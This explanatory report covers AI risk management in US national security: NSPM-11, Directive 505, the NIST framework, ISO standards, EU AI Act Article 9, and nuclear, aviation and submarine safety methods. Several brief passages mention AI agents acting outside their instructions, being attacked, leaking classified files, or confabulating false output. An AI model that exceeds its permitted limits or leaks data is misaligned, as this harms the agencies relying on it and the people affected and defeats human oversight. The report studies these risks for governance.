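
None of the four definitions mentions harm. A watchlist tool that lists 400 innocent people, exactly as its designers expected, performs "as required" unless the agency's requirements limit wrongful listings. The definitions fit the approach of ISO 31000, described in the first section, which measures risk against an organisation's own objectives. The accountability pillar covers concern for the people listed, but it has no definitions or minimum practices.

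Much therefore depends on the documents that the memorandum ordered. The table shows those that bear most directly on risk.

| Document | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September 2026 |
| Updated directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September 2026 |
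| Classified annex | Not named | 3 September 2026 |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance on baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluation | Director of National Intelligence, and the Secretary of War through the NSA director | 3 October 2026 |

All these dates have passed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the agencies met them. White House officials review the risk strategy and the test methods before publication, and the methods may be partly classified, so a document could be finished and in use without being public.

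The governance policy is the most likely place for a new list of minimum practices. Under the memorandum, the policy should be as consistent as is appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office's rules for civilian agencies. As issued in 2025, those rules kept a high-impact category with its own minimum practices, so a policy that followed them closely would restore much of the 2024 framework. The joint risk strategy looks narrower. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, which mainly means protecting them from attackers and breakdowns.

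In October 2026 the White House put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force has 120 days to report, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), so its report would be due in early February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

### What is still in force?

Congress set the firmest requirements in a statute, which a president cannot repeal by memorandum. Under 50 U.S.C. 3334m (reproduced on Congress.wiki), the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the director, must set standards for testing AI models "in proportion to risk". The standards must cover performance, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability and lawfulness across common uses such as translation and recognising objects in images. The director must also apply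 the community's policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems.

This overlaps with the test methods that NSPM-11 ordered, and one document could satisfy both. But a document that covered only tests for reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability would not satisfy the statute, which also lists fairness and lawfulness.

The status of Directive 505 is less certain, as NSPM-11 does not name it. It could count as rescinded "guidance" associated with NSM-25, because its stated aims include advancing NSM-25's goals. But there is a stronger case that it remains in force. ODNI issued it under the National Security Act, a 2023 intelligence authorisation act and Executive Order 12333, the standing order on American intelligence activities. The directive does not list NSM-25 among its authorities, although some of its requirements refer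 to NSM-25. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to update their existing policies once the new guidance arrives, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed.

Official websites don't settle the question. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* includes number 505, but that list is on an archive site. The intelligence community's public site has a page called *SI Ethics* that still lists the 2024 framework, along with the ethics principles and interim guidance on general-purpose models. Somebody has edited the page since September, when an executive order directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some agencies still say "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The listing may mean that officials still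 use the framework, or only that someone updated the term on an old page.

If the directive remains in force, so do the registry, the audits, the 30 days' notice and the rule on classified data, because none of them depends on NSM-25. The common risk framework does depend on it, as does a separate duty to carry out impact assessments consistent with the 2024 documents. The directive could be read as making the 2024 restrictions and practices its own requirements, in which case they still bind the intelligence agencies on the director's authority. It could also be read as referring to a document that no longer has force, in which case the agencies need a common framework but it doesn't have to contain anything in particular. The first reading fits the wording better, since the directive calls for the practices "established in" the 2024 documents, and the White House did establish them. The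 second fits better with what the president was evidently trying to do. The director could resolve the ambiguity with a short amendment.

### The dispute over speed and guardrails

In NSPM-11, the White House argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption and left agencies dependent on single suppliers, while rivals deployed their own systems with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum adds that NSM-25 was outdated and burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

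These complaints have some basis in the 2024 framework, which required new officers, boards, inventories and annual reports. It also told chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance and to favour uses that would advance "equitable outcomes". Months of paperwork could also lead to deaths if they delay a better translation tool that would have caught a warning of an attack in time.

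But the memorandum does not name any tool that the old rules delayed. The minimum practices were compulsory mainly for high-impact uses, so most would not have applied to a program that summarised public news. The chief AI officer could also waive a practice that seriously obstructed critical work. The complaint about bureaucracy is more convincing as a criticism of the boards and reports than of the duty to test a watchlist tool before using it.

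EPIC, an American privacy group, makes the opposite complaint in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, arguing that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy and gives agencies little information on how to protect them. Comparing the two texts mostly supports this. NSPM-11 has no public counterpart to the ban on inferring someone's politics from biometrics, the requirement for human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons, or the test of whether benefits outweigh risks.

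However, the loss is smaller than the number of old prohibitions suggests. Two of the nine forbade only what was already unlawful, such as "unlawfully" suppressing free speech, and the memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance has the same limitation. The rule about warnings on AI-only reports partly survives in Directive 505's requirement to tell recipients about AI-produced data, if the directive is still in force. EPIC goes too far in saying that most of the memorandum runs contrary to protecting rights, because much of it concerns computing facilities, hiring and training, which could serve agencies whether or not they are careful.

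Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is more mixed. It covers what the memorandum does well, where it falls short and what Congress should do next.

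The two policies arguably have more in common than either side admits. Both require testing, hold named people responsible, and require AI to respect constitutional rights. Speed and assurance can also support each other. If every agency used the same test methods, the CIA could use the NSA's test results for a model instead of repeating the work, and adopt the model sooner with better evidence. But this depends on what the methods contain and whether a bad result can stop an agency from using a tool. The memorandum leaves both questions to the documents it ordered.

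The timing is harder to defend. The old rules ended on 5 June and their replacement was not due until 3 September, although the president could have kept the old rules in force until the new ones were ready. An agency that started using a new watchlist tool in July still had to obey the Constitution, the statutes and its own internal policies. Its lawyers' reading of Directive 505 determined whether it also had to weigh the tool's benefits against the risk to innocent people.

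## What do the frameworks written for AI add?

An agency that cannot wait for the White House's replacement rules could borrow from existing AI frameworks from other bodies. The best known in the United States is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress requested in a 2020 law. It is voluntary and meant for any organisation and any use of AI. Two international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, cover similar topics, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires some of the same work. All four turn the general risk cycle into more specific questions about AI, but none sets a limit on acceptable risk.

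### The four functions

NIST divides the work into four "functions". Govern deals with the organisation, including its policies, training and named responsibilities. Map involves establishing what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. Measure involves testing the system and tracking its risks. Manage involves deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to use the system at all. NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern first and then start on Map, but lets them work in any order.

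The functions contain 19 categories, divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome rather than a task. For example, Map 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST's crosswalk, a table that matches the functions to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894, also shows where the functions fall in the ISO 31000 cycle.

| Function | Subcategories | An example, shortened | Matching parts of ISO 31000 |
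|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Keep an inventory of AI systems (1.6) | Leadership, roles and resources, which ISO treats separately from the cycle |
| Map | 18 | Document the limits of what the system knows (2.2) | Scope and criteria, identification, analysis, recording |
| Measure | 22 | Record any risk that nobody can measure (1.1) | Criteria, part of identification, analysis, evaluation, monitoring, recording |
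| Manage | 13 | Make someone responsible for switching off a system that misbehaves (2.4) | Treatment, monitoring, recording |

The match is not exact. Estimating likelihood falls under both Map and Measure. If an agency gave each function to a different team, both teams might estimate the likelihood of the same risk, or each might assume the other had done it. Listing existing safeguards is part of identification in the ISO/IEC standard but falls under Measure in the crosswalk.

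NIST found no match in its framework for ISO's communication and consultation, which is odd because the framework calls for consultation in several places. Govern 5 calls for feedback from people outside the development team, and Measure 3.3 calls for a way for affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. The difference seems to be in layout, since ISO makes consultation a separate activity that accompanies every step, while NIST spreads it across the subcategories. An agency using NIST's text therefore has to gather the pieces itself.

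ISO 31000 is a general standard for managing any kind of risk, and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework mainly adds prompts specific to AI. Under the NIST framework, organisations should consider whether a method without AI would do the job (Manage 2.1), monitor any pre-trained models they build on (Manage 3.2), and show that a system can fail safely when it encounters something beyond its knowledge (Measure 2.6). Some of the prompts are weaker than they look. For example, Measure 1.3 calls for assessors who did not build the system, but they can be colleagues of the people who did.

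### Seven traits of trustworthy AI

NIST also names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It should be:

- fit for its purpose, and consistently so
- unlikely to endanger people, property or the environment
- able to resist attacks and recover from shocks
- transparent to outsiders, with people accountable for it
- possible to understand, both in how it works and in what its output means
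- careful with personal information
- fair, with its harmful biases kept under control

The first trait is the base for the others, since a watchlist tool that cannot identify terrorists is not worth having, however well it protects privacy. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other traits, because outsiders struggle to check any of them in a system they cannot inspect.

Some of this overlaps with NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, whose definition of reliability is almost the same as the one NIST took from an international standard. Its definition of robustness is also close to NIST's, but NIST adds that a robust system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. If a watchlist tool receives names in an unfamiliar alphabet, for example, passing them to a human would be better than guessing.

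The traits can conflict. For example, an agency may want to check whether its watchlist tool wrongly lists more people from one ethnic group than from others. To do so, it needs to know the ethnicity of the people in its test data, but it may have good privacy reasons not to collect that information. NIST accepts that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but not settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It asks only that organisations resolve the trade-off openly and be able to justify the result.

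### One subcategory, from text to action

In Manage 1.4, NIST asks organisations to document the residual risks that a system poses to its users and to anyone who acquires it later. NIST also publishes a companion, the Playbook, which suggests actions for this and every other subcategory. NIST describes it as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full.

NIST's *Manage*, one of the Playbook's four parts, suggests three actions for Manage 1.4. Suppose the agency with the message classifier wants to share both the classifier and the second check with another agency.

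1. **Record the residual risks in the response plan, and note which ones the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely treated.** The agency writes that the two checks together should miss 0.6% of important messages, or about 11 a year, and that a named official has accepted this. It adds that the figure assumes independent errors, and that a shared blind spot for one dialect would raise it to about 24.
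2. **Set up a procedure for disclosing these risks.** The second agency receives the entry before it receives the tool.
3. **Explain the known limitations and the requirements for safe operation, with suggested warning labels.** The label might read "Text only. Not tested on transcripts of speech."

The Playbook then lists questions to answer in writing, such as who will maintain and re-verify the system and how they will document updates. The reading list for this function includes the intelligence community's ethics framework and US banking guidance on model risk.

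The exercise is worth doing because the second agency can estimate its own misses before it relies on the tool. If it receives 50 important messages a day instead of 5, the same 0.6% miss rate means about 110 misses a year. But completing the paperwork would have satisfied Manage 1.4 whatever the first agency's numbers were, even if it had recorded 24 misses a year against a threshold of 12.

The framework also defines residual risk in two ways. Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", while an earlier part uses the usual definition, the risk that remains after treatment. The 11 misses clearly count under the usual definition. Under the one in Manage 1.4, an official could argue for leaving them out, because the agency did mitigate that risk by adding the second check.

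### Profiles

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. An organisation can also write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it wants to, then plan its work around the differences. For example, an agency might find that it has an inventory of its AI systems but no way for a wrongly listed traveller to appeal. A third kind of profile covers a technology that many sectors use.

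The Generative AI Profile is of this third kind. NIST released it in July 2024, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for it. The profile covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It defines twelve risks that these systems create or make worse, and suggests just over 200 actions, each tied to a subcategory of the main framework. One of the risks is "confabulation", meaning confident but false output, such as the nonexistent football match in the West Midlands Police report. Others include easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, leaks of personal data, and people trusting a system too much.

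NIST concentrated on four topics in this profile: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where material came from and whether AI made or altered it). Many of the actions are simple, such as checking the sources and citations in a system's output, which would have exposed the invented match within minutes. The main framework is less direct about this, since its nearest subcategory covers only whether the system is "valid and reliable".

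### The position in December 2026

Version 1.0 of the framework is nearly four years old and still in use while NIST revises it. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, asked the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST will update the Playbook after the framework.

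The cuts may have little effect on the main text. The 2023 version does not use the words "misinformation" or "climate change", so the cuts would mostly affect passages about diversity. The Generative AI Profile could lose more, because two of its twelve risks concern the integrity of information and the environment. One possible cut to the main text would matter for safety. Govern 3 is about workforce diversity and inclusion, but it also has a subcategory on defining who oversees an AI system and how, which would be lost if an editor deleted the whole category.

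NIST is at an early stage of developing a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces a concept note of 7 April 2026 that sets out a plan for the profile. The need is fairly urgent if Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are right in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

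In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents under training or evaluation act outside their instructions. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to counter them, with comments due by 18 December. Both documents call the technology "super intelligence", following the September executive order, but Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

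These texts will help a team whose agent has been attacked or has gone beyond its limits. They help less with the earlier decision of whether to give an agent access to, say, an agency's email and case files. For that, an organisation still has to interpret subcategories that NIST wrote in 2022 and 2023, when few AI systems could do much more than produce output for a person to read.

### Does anyone know whether it works?

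In its 2023 framework, NIST deferred measuring the framework's effectiveness and encouraged users to judge whether it had helped. NIST also collects examples of organisations that use it. These show that the framework is usable, but organisations are more likely to volunteer examples that went well, and a success story cannot show what would have happened without the framework.

There are few reliable figures on how organisations use the NIST framework, and its design makes them hard to produce. Organisations can choose which subcategories to adopt, so a company that has adopted three and a company that has adopted all 72 can both truthfully say in a survey that they use the framework. A better study would have outsiders score each organisation on the subcategories, then follow the organisations for several years to see whether the high scorers had fewer or milder incidents. Until someone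 does this, the main argument for the framework is that its contents are sensible.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

Of the frameworks written for AI, ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, follows the cycle in ISO 31000 most closely. Most of its additions concern identifying risks, which ISO 31000 covers in one short clause. The AI standard splits this step into five parts: assets and their value, sources of risk, possible events and outcomes, existing safeguards, and consequences. Its annexes list common sources of AI risk and match the steps of the cycle to the stages of a system's life.

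For the message classifier, "assets" would include the agency's reputation and the privacy of the people whose messages it intercepts. Someone working through the five parts is therefore a little more likely to notice harm to outsiders than someone who starts only from the agency's objectives. But the document is guidance, so nobody can certify that an organisation has followed it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is designed for certification. It requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, set criteria for acceptable risk, assess and treat its AI risks, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 safeguards, from data quality to reporting concerns, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. The organisation must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. Although the standard belongs to the "organisational" camp,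 this requirement brings it closer to Guide 51's view of risk.

An outside auditor then checks the documents, interviews staff and looks at a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, and covers only the parts of the organisation listed in its scope. A company could certify the division that makes its customer-service chatbot and leave out the one that sells software to spy agencies, so a buyer should read the scope first.

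Suppose a supplier offers an agency a watchlist tool that falls within the scope of the supplier's certificate. The certificate is decent evidence that somebody at the supplier is responsible for the tool's risks, that the supplier assessed those risks and recorded the results, and that staff have a way to report problems. A supplier without these may not notice a fault for months. But the agency cannot learn from the certificate how many innocent people the tool lists, because the auditor did not test the tool. The supplier also chose its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it would still hold the certificate if it replaced the underlying model a week after the audit.

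The agency would still need test results for the version it plans to use, on data like its own.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 sets out the risk management that the AI Act demands for high-risk systems. The duty falls on a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, and lasts for the system's whole life. High-risk uses include many in policing, border control, hiring and education. The process has four steps:

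1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that come to light once the system is on the market.
4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks.

Those measures follow the order of preference in Guide 51, with design changes first, as far as they are technically feasible, and information and training for users last. Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it does not make a software company responsible for everything a police force might do with its product.

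Two provisions of the Act concern thresholds. The residual risk must be "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but the Act doesn't define an acceptable level. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. This testing requirement is firmer than anything in the NIST framework. A provider that set a limit of 50 wrongful listings per million people cannot simply raise it to 500 after the test. But it can still choose a high limit at the start, and for most of the high-risk uses in the Act, the provider checks its own compliance before it sells the system, though national authorities can investigate afterwards.

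The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write supporting standards, and their draft on risk management is prEN 18228. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company this presumption. Europe wanted a separate standard mainly because the Act focuses on whether a product endangers people, while the ISO/IEC texts focus on the organisation.

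Both the standards and the law have been delayed. As passed in 2024, the Act applied Article 9 to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, no provider has to comply with Article 9 yet.

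The Act's national security exemption would leave intelligence agencies largely outside its scope. The exemption covers private companies as well as public bodies, but only for systems that they use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European security service passed its profiling tool to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act would apply to that use. American agencies could benefit indirectly. A company that also sells its product in Europe will eventually need an Article 9 file with the product's hazards, tests and residual risks, and an agency could ask to see that file before signing a contract.

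### Does it matter that nobody sets a threshold?

The main objection to these frameworks is that an organisation can follow them and still run a dangerous system. In the watchlist example, the agency enters the tool in an inventory, names a responsible official, consults privacy lawyers, and finds in testing that the tool wrongly lists 400 people per million. It then sets its tolerance at 500, accepts the residual risk and documents it for the border officers who will use the list. This satisfies Map 1.5 and Manage 1.4. It also satisfies the part of Measure 2.6 that requires residual risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance, although the same tool would have failed if the agency had set its tolerance at 50.

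NIST says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because the acceptable level depends heavily on the setting and changes over time. It advises organisations to follow the limits already set by their law or sector, and to define a reasonable tolerance where there are none. This is a convincing reason to leave out numbers. A limit of 12 missed messages a year would be irrelevant to a hospital, and any figure loose enough to suit both a spam filter and a watchlist would be useless for the watchlist.

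The framework is also not quite as permissive as the objection suggests. When a risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already happening or the risk is catastrophic, NIST tells organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage it. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists decommissioning systems that exceed the risk tolerance among the main recommendations in Manage. But the organisation that wants to use the system also decides whether the risk is unacceptable, and nobody checks its decision.

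The defence works best where a sector has a regulator to supply the missing details. In banking, the OCC (2026), which supervises American national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, with illustrative risk tiers. The tiers do not set limits on harm, but they let someone outside the bank question how it has classified a system. The intelligence agencies currently have no public equivalent, though NSPM-11 ordered documents that could provide one. Until those appear, an agency that looks to the NIST framework for a threshold will find an instruction to set its own. NIST concedes that where people cannot yet settle on a tolerance, a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable". That may well be true of some intelligence uses of frontier models.

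The defence also omits a middle course, in which a general framework can govern how organisations set thresholds without choosing the numbers. It could require them to fix the limit before they see any test results, have someone outside the project approve it, and report any later change to an overseer. Article 9 already includes the first rule. These rules don't depend on the sector, so the variety of AI uses is no reason to leave them out. In the watchlist case, an official would have found it much harder to defend a limit of 500 to an outsider before anyone knew that the tool would score 400.

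Thresholds have their own problems. NIST warns that people can oversimplify or game a metric, and an agency with a limit on missed messages has a reason to test its classifier on easy ones. A limit is also only as useful as the estimate it is compared with. The agency can count wrongful listings and estimate missed messages from tests, but it has no comparable data on how often an AI agent with access to classified files would leak them. A limit of one leak in a thousand years would look rigorous, but the agency would have to guess whether the agent met it.

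## How do nuclear power, aviation and submarine programmes judge that a system is safe enough?

Too few meltdowns have happened for nuclear engineers to measure their rate by counting. An intelligence agency has the same problem with leaks from an AI agent. The nuclear industry therefore combines two methods. Deterministic safety analysis is a pass-or-fail check that a plant survives a fixed list of severe scenarios, however unlikely they are. Probabilistic safety analysis estimates how often each chain of failures occurs and how much harm it does.

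Touzet and colleagues explain that deterministic analysis is deliberately pessimistic. Engineers assume bad starting conditions, slow operators and extra equipment failures. In a probabilistic analysis they use their best estimates, because exaggerating every risk would hide the ones that matter most. Aviation and the US submarine force also use both methods, though in very different proportions.

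### Design-basis accidents

Nuclear engineers call the scenarios on the fixed list "design-basis accidents". A classic example is the sudden break of a large pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. Designers don't have to calculate how likely the break is, but they must show that the emergency cooling would still protect the fuel even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. In the United States, for example, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

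A company can't pass this test by arguing that its pipes hardly ever break. But a plant can pass and still be unsafe if the list omits or underestimates a hazard. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant's designers had allowed for a wave of about 3 metres, and its operator had later raised that figure to only about 6.

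### Event trees and fault trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) frames probabilistic analysis as three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as the loss of the reactor's normal water supply. They then draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each system that could respond works or fails. Paths through the tree can end in a safe recovery or a damaged core.

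*PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, by the American campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives an example with invented numbers. A reactor's normal water supply stops, and five other systems might replace it. One of them, a pump built for a different job, can supply enough water only 5% of the time. The core is damaged only if all five systems fail, which happens in 0.3% of cases.

Each branch needs a probability, and analysts often get it from a fault tree. They start with a failure, such as "the pump delivers no water", and work backwards to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough, the chance of failure is roughly the sum of their chances. For example, if the motor burns out 0.4% of the time, a valve sticks 0.3% of the time, and 0.3% of the time someone has left a valve closed after maintenance, the pump fails about 1% of the time. If two things must go wrong together, such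 as the power grid and the diesel generator both failing, analysts multiply the chances instead.

A full analysis can include thousands of these sequences and has three levels. Level 1 adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core, which gives the core damage frequency. Level 2 covers whether the containment building then fails and how much radioactive material escapes. Level 3 estimates the illnesses and contaminated land that follow. Each level uses the results of the one before, as the NRC explains. American regulators compare the Level 1 result with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

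The agency with the message classifier has reached only something like Level 1, because it can estimate missed messages but not the resulting harm.

### Safeguards that fail together

Two backup pumps that each fail 1 time in 100 will fail together 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If instead a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice, the pumps will fail together about 1 time in 1,000.

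- Shared causes disable both pumps with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Each pump's other failures have a probability of 0.009, so they coincide by chance with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
- The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 925.

The pumps therefore fail together at nearly eleven times the rate given by simple multiplication. If the main water supply stops once every ten years and only these two pumps can replace it, an analyst who assumes they fail independently will expect core damage once in 100,000 years. The correct figure is about once in 9,250 years, which misses the regulators' benchmark.

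Adding a third identical pump hardly helps, because the table assumes that a shared cause disables every pump at once.

| Pumps | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 10% | 1 in 925 |
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three | 10% | 1 in 999 |
| Two | 1% | 1 in 5,050 |

Defence in depth, the nuclear industry's policy of putting several layers of protection between a fault and the public, calls for layers that are "redundant and diverse", in the University of Idaho's phrase. The layers include physical barriers such as the containment building, automatic systems such as emergency pumps, and human procedures such as evacuation plans. The policy calls for diversity because making two pumps less alike does far more good than adding a third. American rules require many reactors to have some backup equipment that differs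 from the main shutdown system. For the message classifier, the equivalent would be a second check that developers trained on different data or built in a different way.

The 10% figure is the weak point because analysts estimate it from records of equipment that failed together, and those records are sparse for well-run plants and don't exist for new designs.

### Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, better known as WASH-1400, was the first to apply these probabilistic methods to whole nuclear plants, and it was heavily criticised. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists its unsound comparisons of risks, incomplete data, faulty calculations and limited peer review. An official review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).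 The commission accepted these criticisms in early 1979 and told its staff to be cautious with such methods.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Someone had also left valves closed on the backup water lines, so for eight minutes three backup pumps ran without delivering water to the steam generators. This was a common-cause failure, though investigators concluded that it mostly added to the confusion.

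Before the Three Mile Island accident, deterministic analysts had concentrated on dramatic events such as the break of a large pipe, while WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as significant causes of meltdowns. Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission slowly returned to the method, which it had sidelined shortly before the accident.

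The accident did much less to confirm the study's numbers. According to *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, it happened after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, which was consistent with the study's estimate for a release of that kind. But a single accident is weak evidence for a rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 70 reactor-years to 1 in 16,000. WASH-1400 was still valuable for describing what could go wrong, and a fault tree can be useful for this even when its probabilities are poor. However, the study did not prevent the accident, which happened more than three years after it was published.

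### One in a billion flight hours

American and European regulators classify each possible failure in an airliner's systems by how bad its effects would be. A "catastrophic" failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people. Each such failure must be expected to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit comes from rough arithmetic. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them. This set the limit for each failure at one per billion flight hours.

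A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate of once in a billion hours by flying. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, and the result depends heavily on whether failures share a cause. Three systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours will all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours if their failures are independent, but about once in 10,000 hours if a tenth of their failures share a cause.

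Regulators therefore add deterministic rules, which apply however improbable a failure is. A single failure must never be able to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must also prove that an airliner can climb away safely if an engine fails during takeoff when the aircraft is already going too fast to stop on the runway.

Regulators treat software differently because it doesn't wear out like a pump, and nobody has a convincing way to calculate how likely it is to contain a fatal mistake. They instead require more rigorous development and testing as the possible consequences get worse. This is reasonable, but it means that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours doesn't cover programming errors.

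### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. Boeing's engineers assumed that if it activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. They therefore rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". The rules allow a major failure to happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single fault.

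In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta repeatedly triggered MCAS. The pilots lost control and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 another false sensor reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without reproducing the sensor fault. On the real flights, the faulty reading also made the control column shake violently and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with several apparent emergencies at once. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator years earlier, and had judged the result catastrophic.

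Boeing's analysis would have failed even with perfect arithmetic, because its assumption about how pilots would respond put MCAS in a category with a limit 10,000 times looser than the one for catastrophic failures. The assumption also meant that the ban on catastrophic single failures didn't apply. That ban would have forced Boeing to use a second sensor or limit what the software could do. Nuclear engineers routinely assume that operators respond late, and a similar deterministic test with slow, confused pilots might well have exposed the problem.

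Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that past data predict future risk badly because a system's design, use or surroundings nearly always change. Experience with earlier 737s, for example, was little help in judging the risk of MCAS, because their pilots had never had to deal with it.

Estimating the risk correctly was not enough to prevent a second crash. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, calculated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after the Ethiopian crash. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only when both detect a problem, and only once each time they do.

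### SUBSAFE

The US Navy relies much less on estimates. On 10 April 1963 its new submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice in the air pipes probably kept the crew from emptying the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

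The Navy already had evidence that many of Thresher's joints might be bad. The submarine had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type, and during its last maintenance the shipyard tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

Two months after the sinking, the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes handle fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE's narrow scope makes it easier to have non-negotiable requirements.

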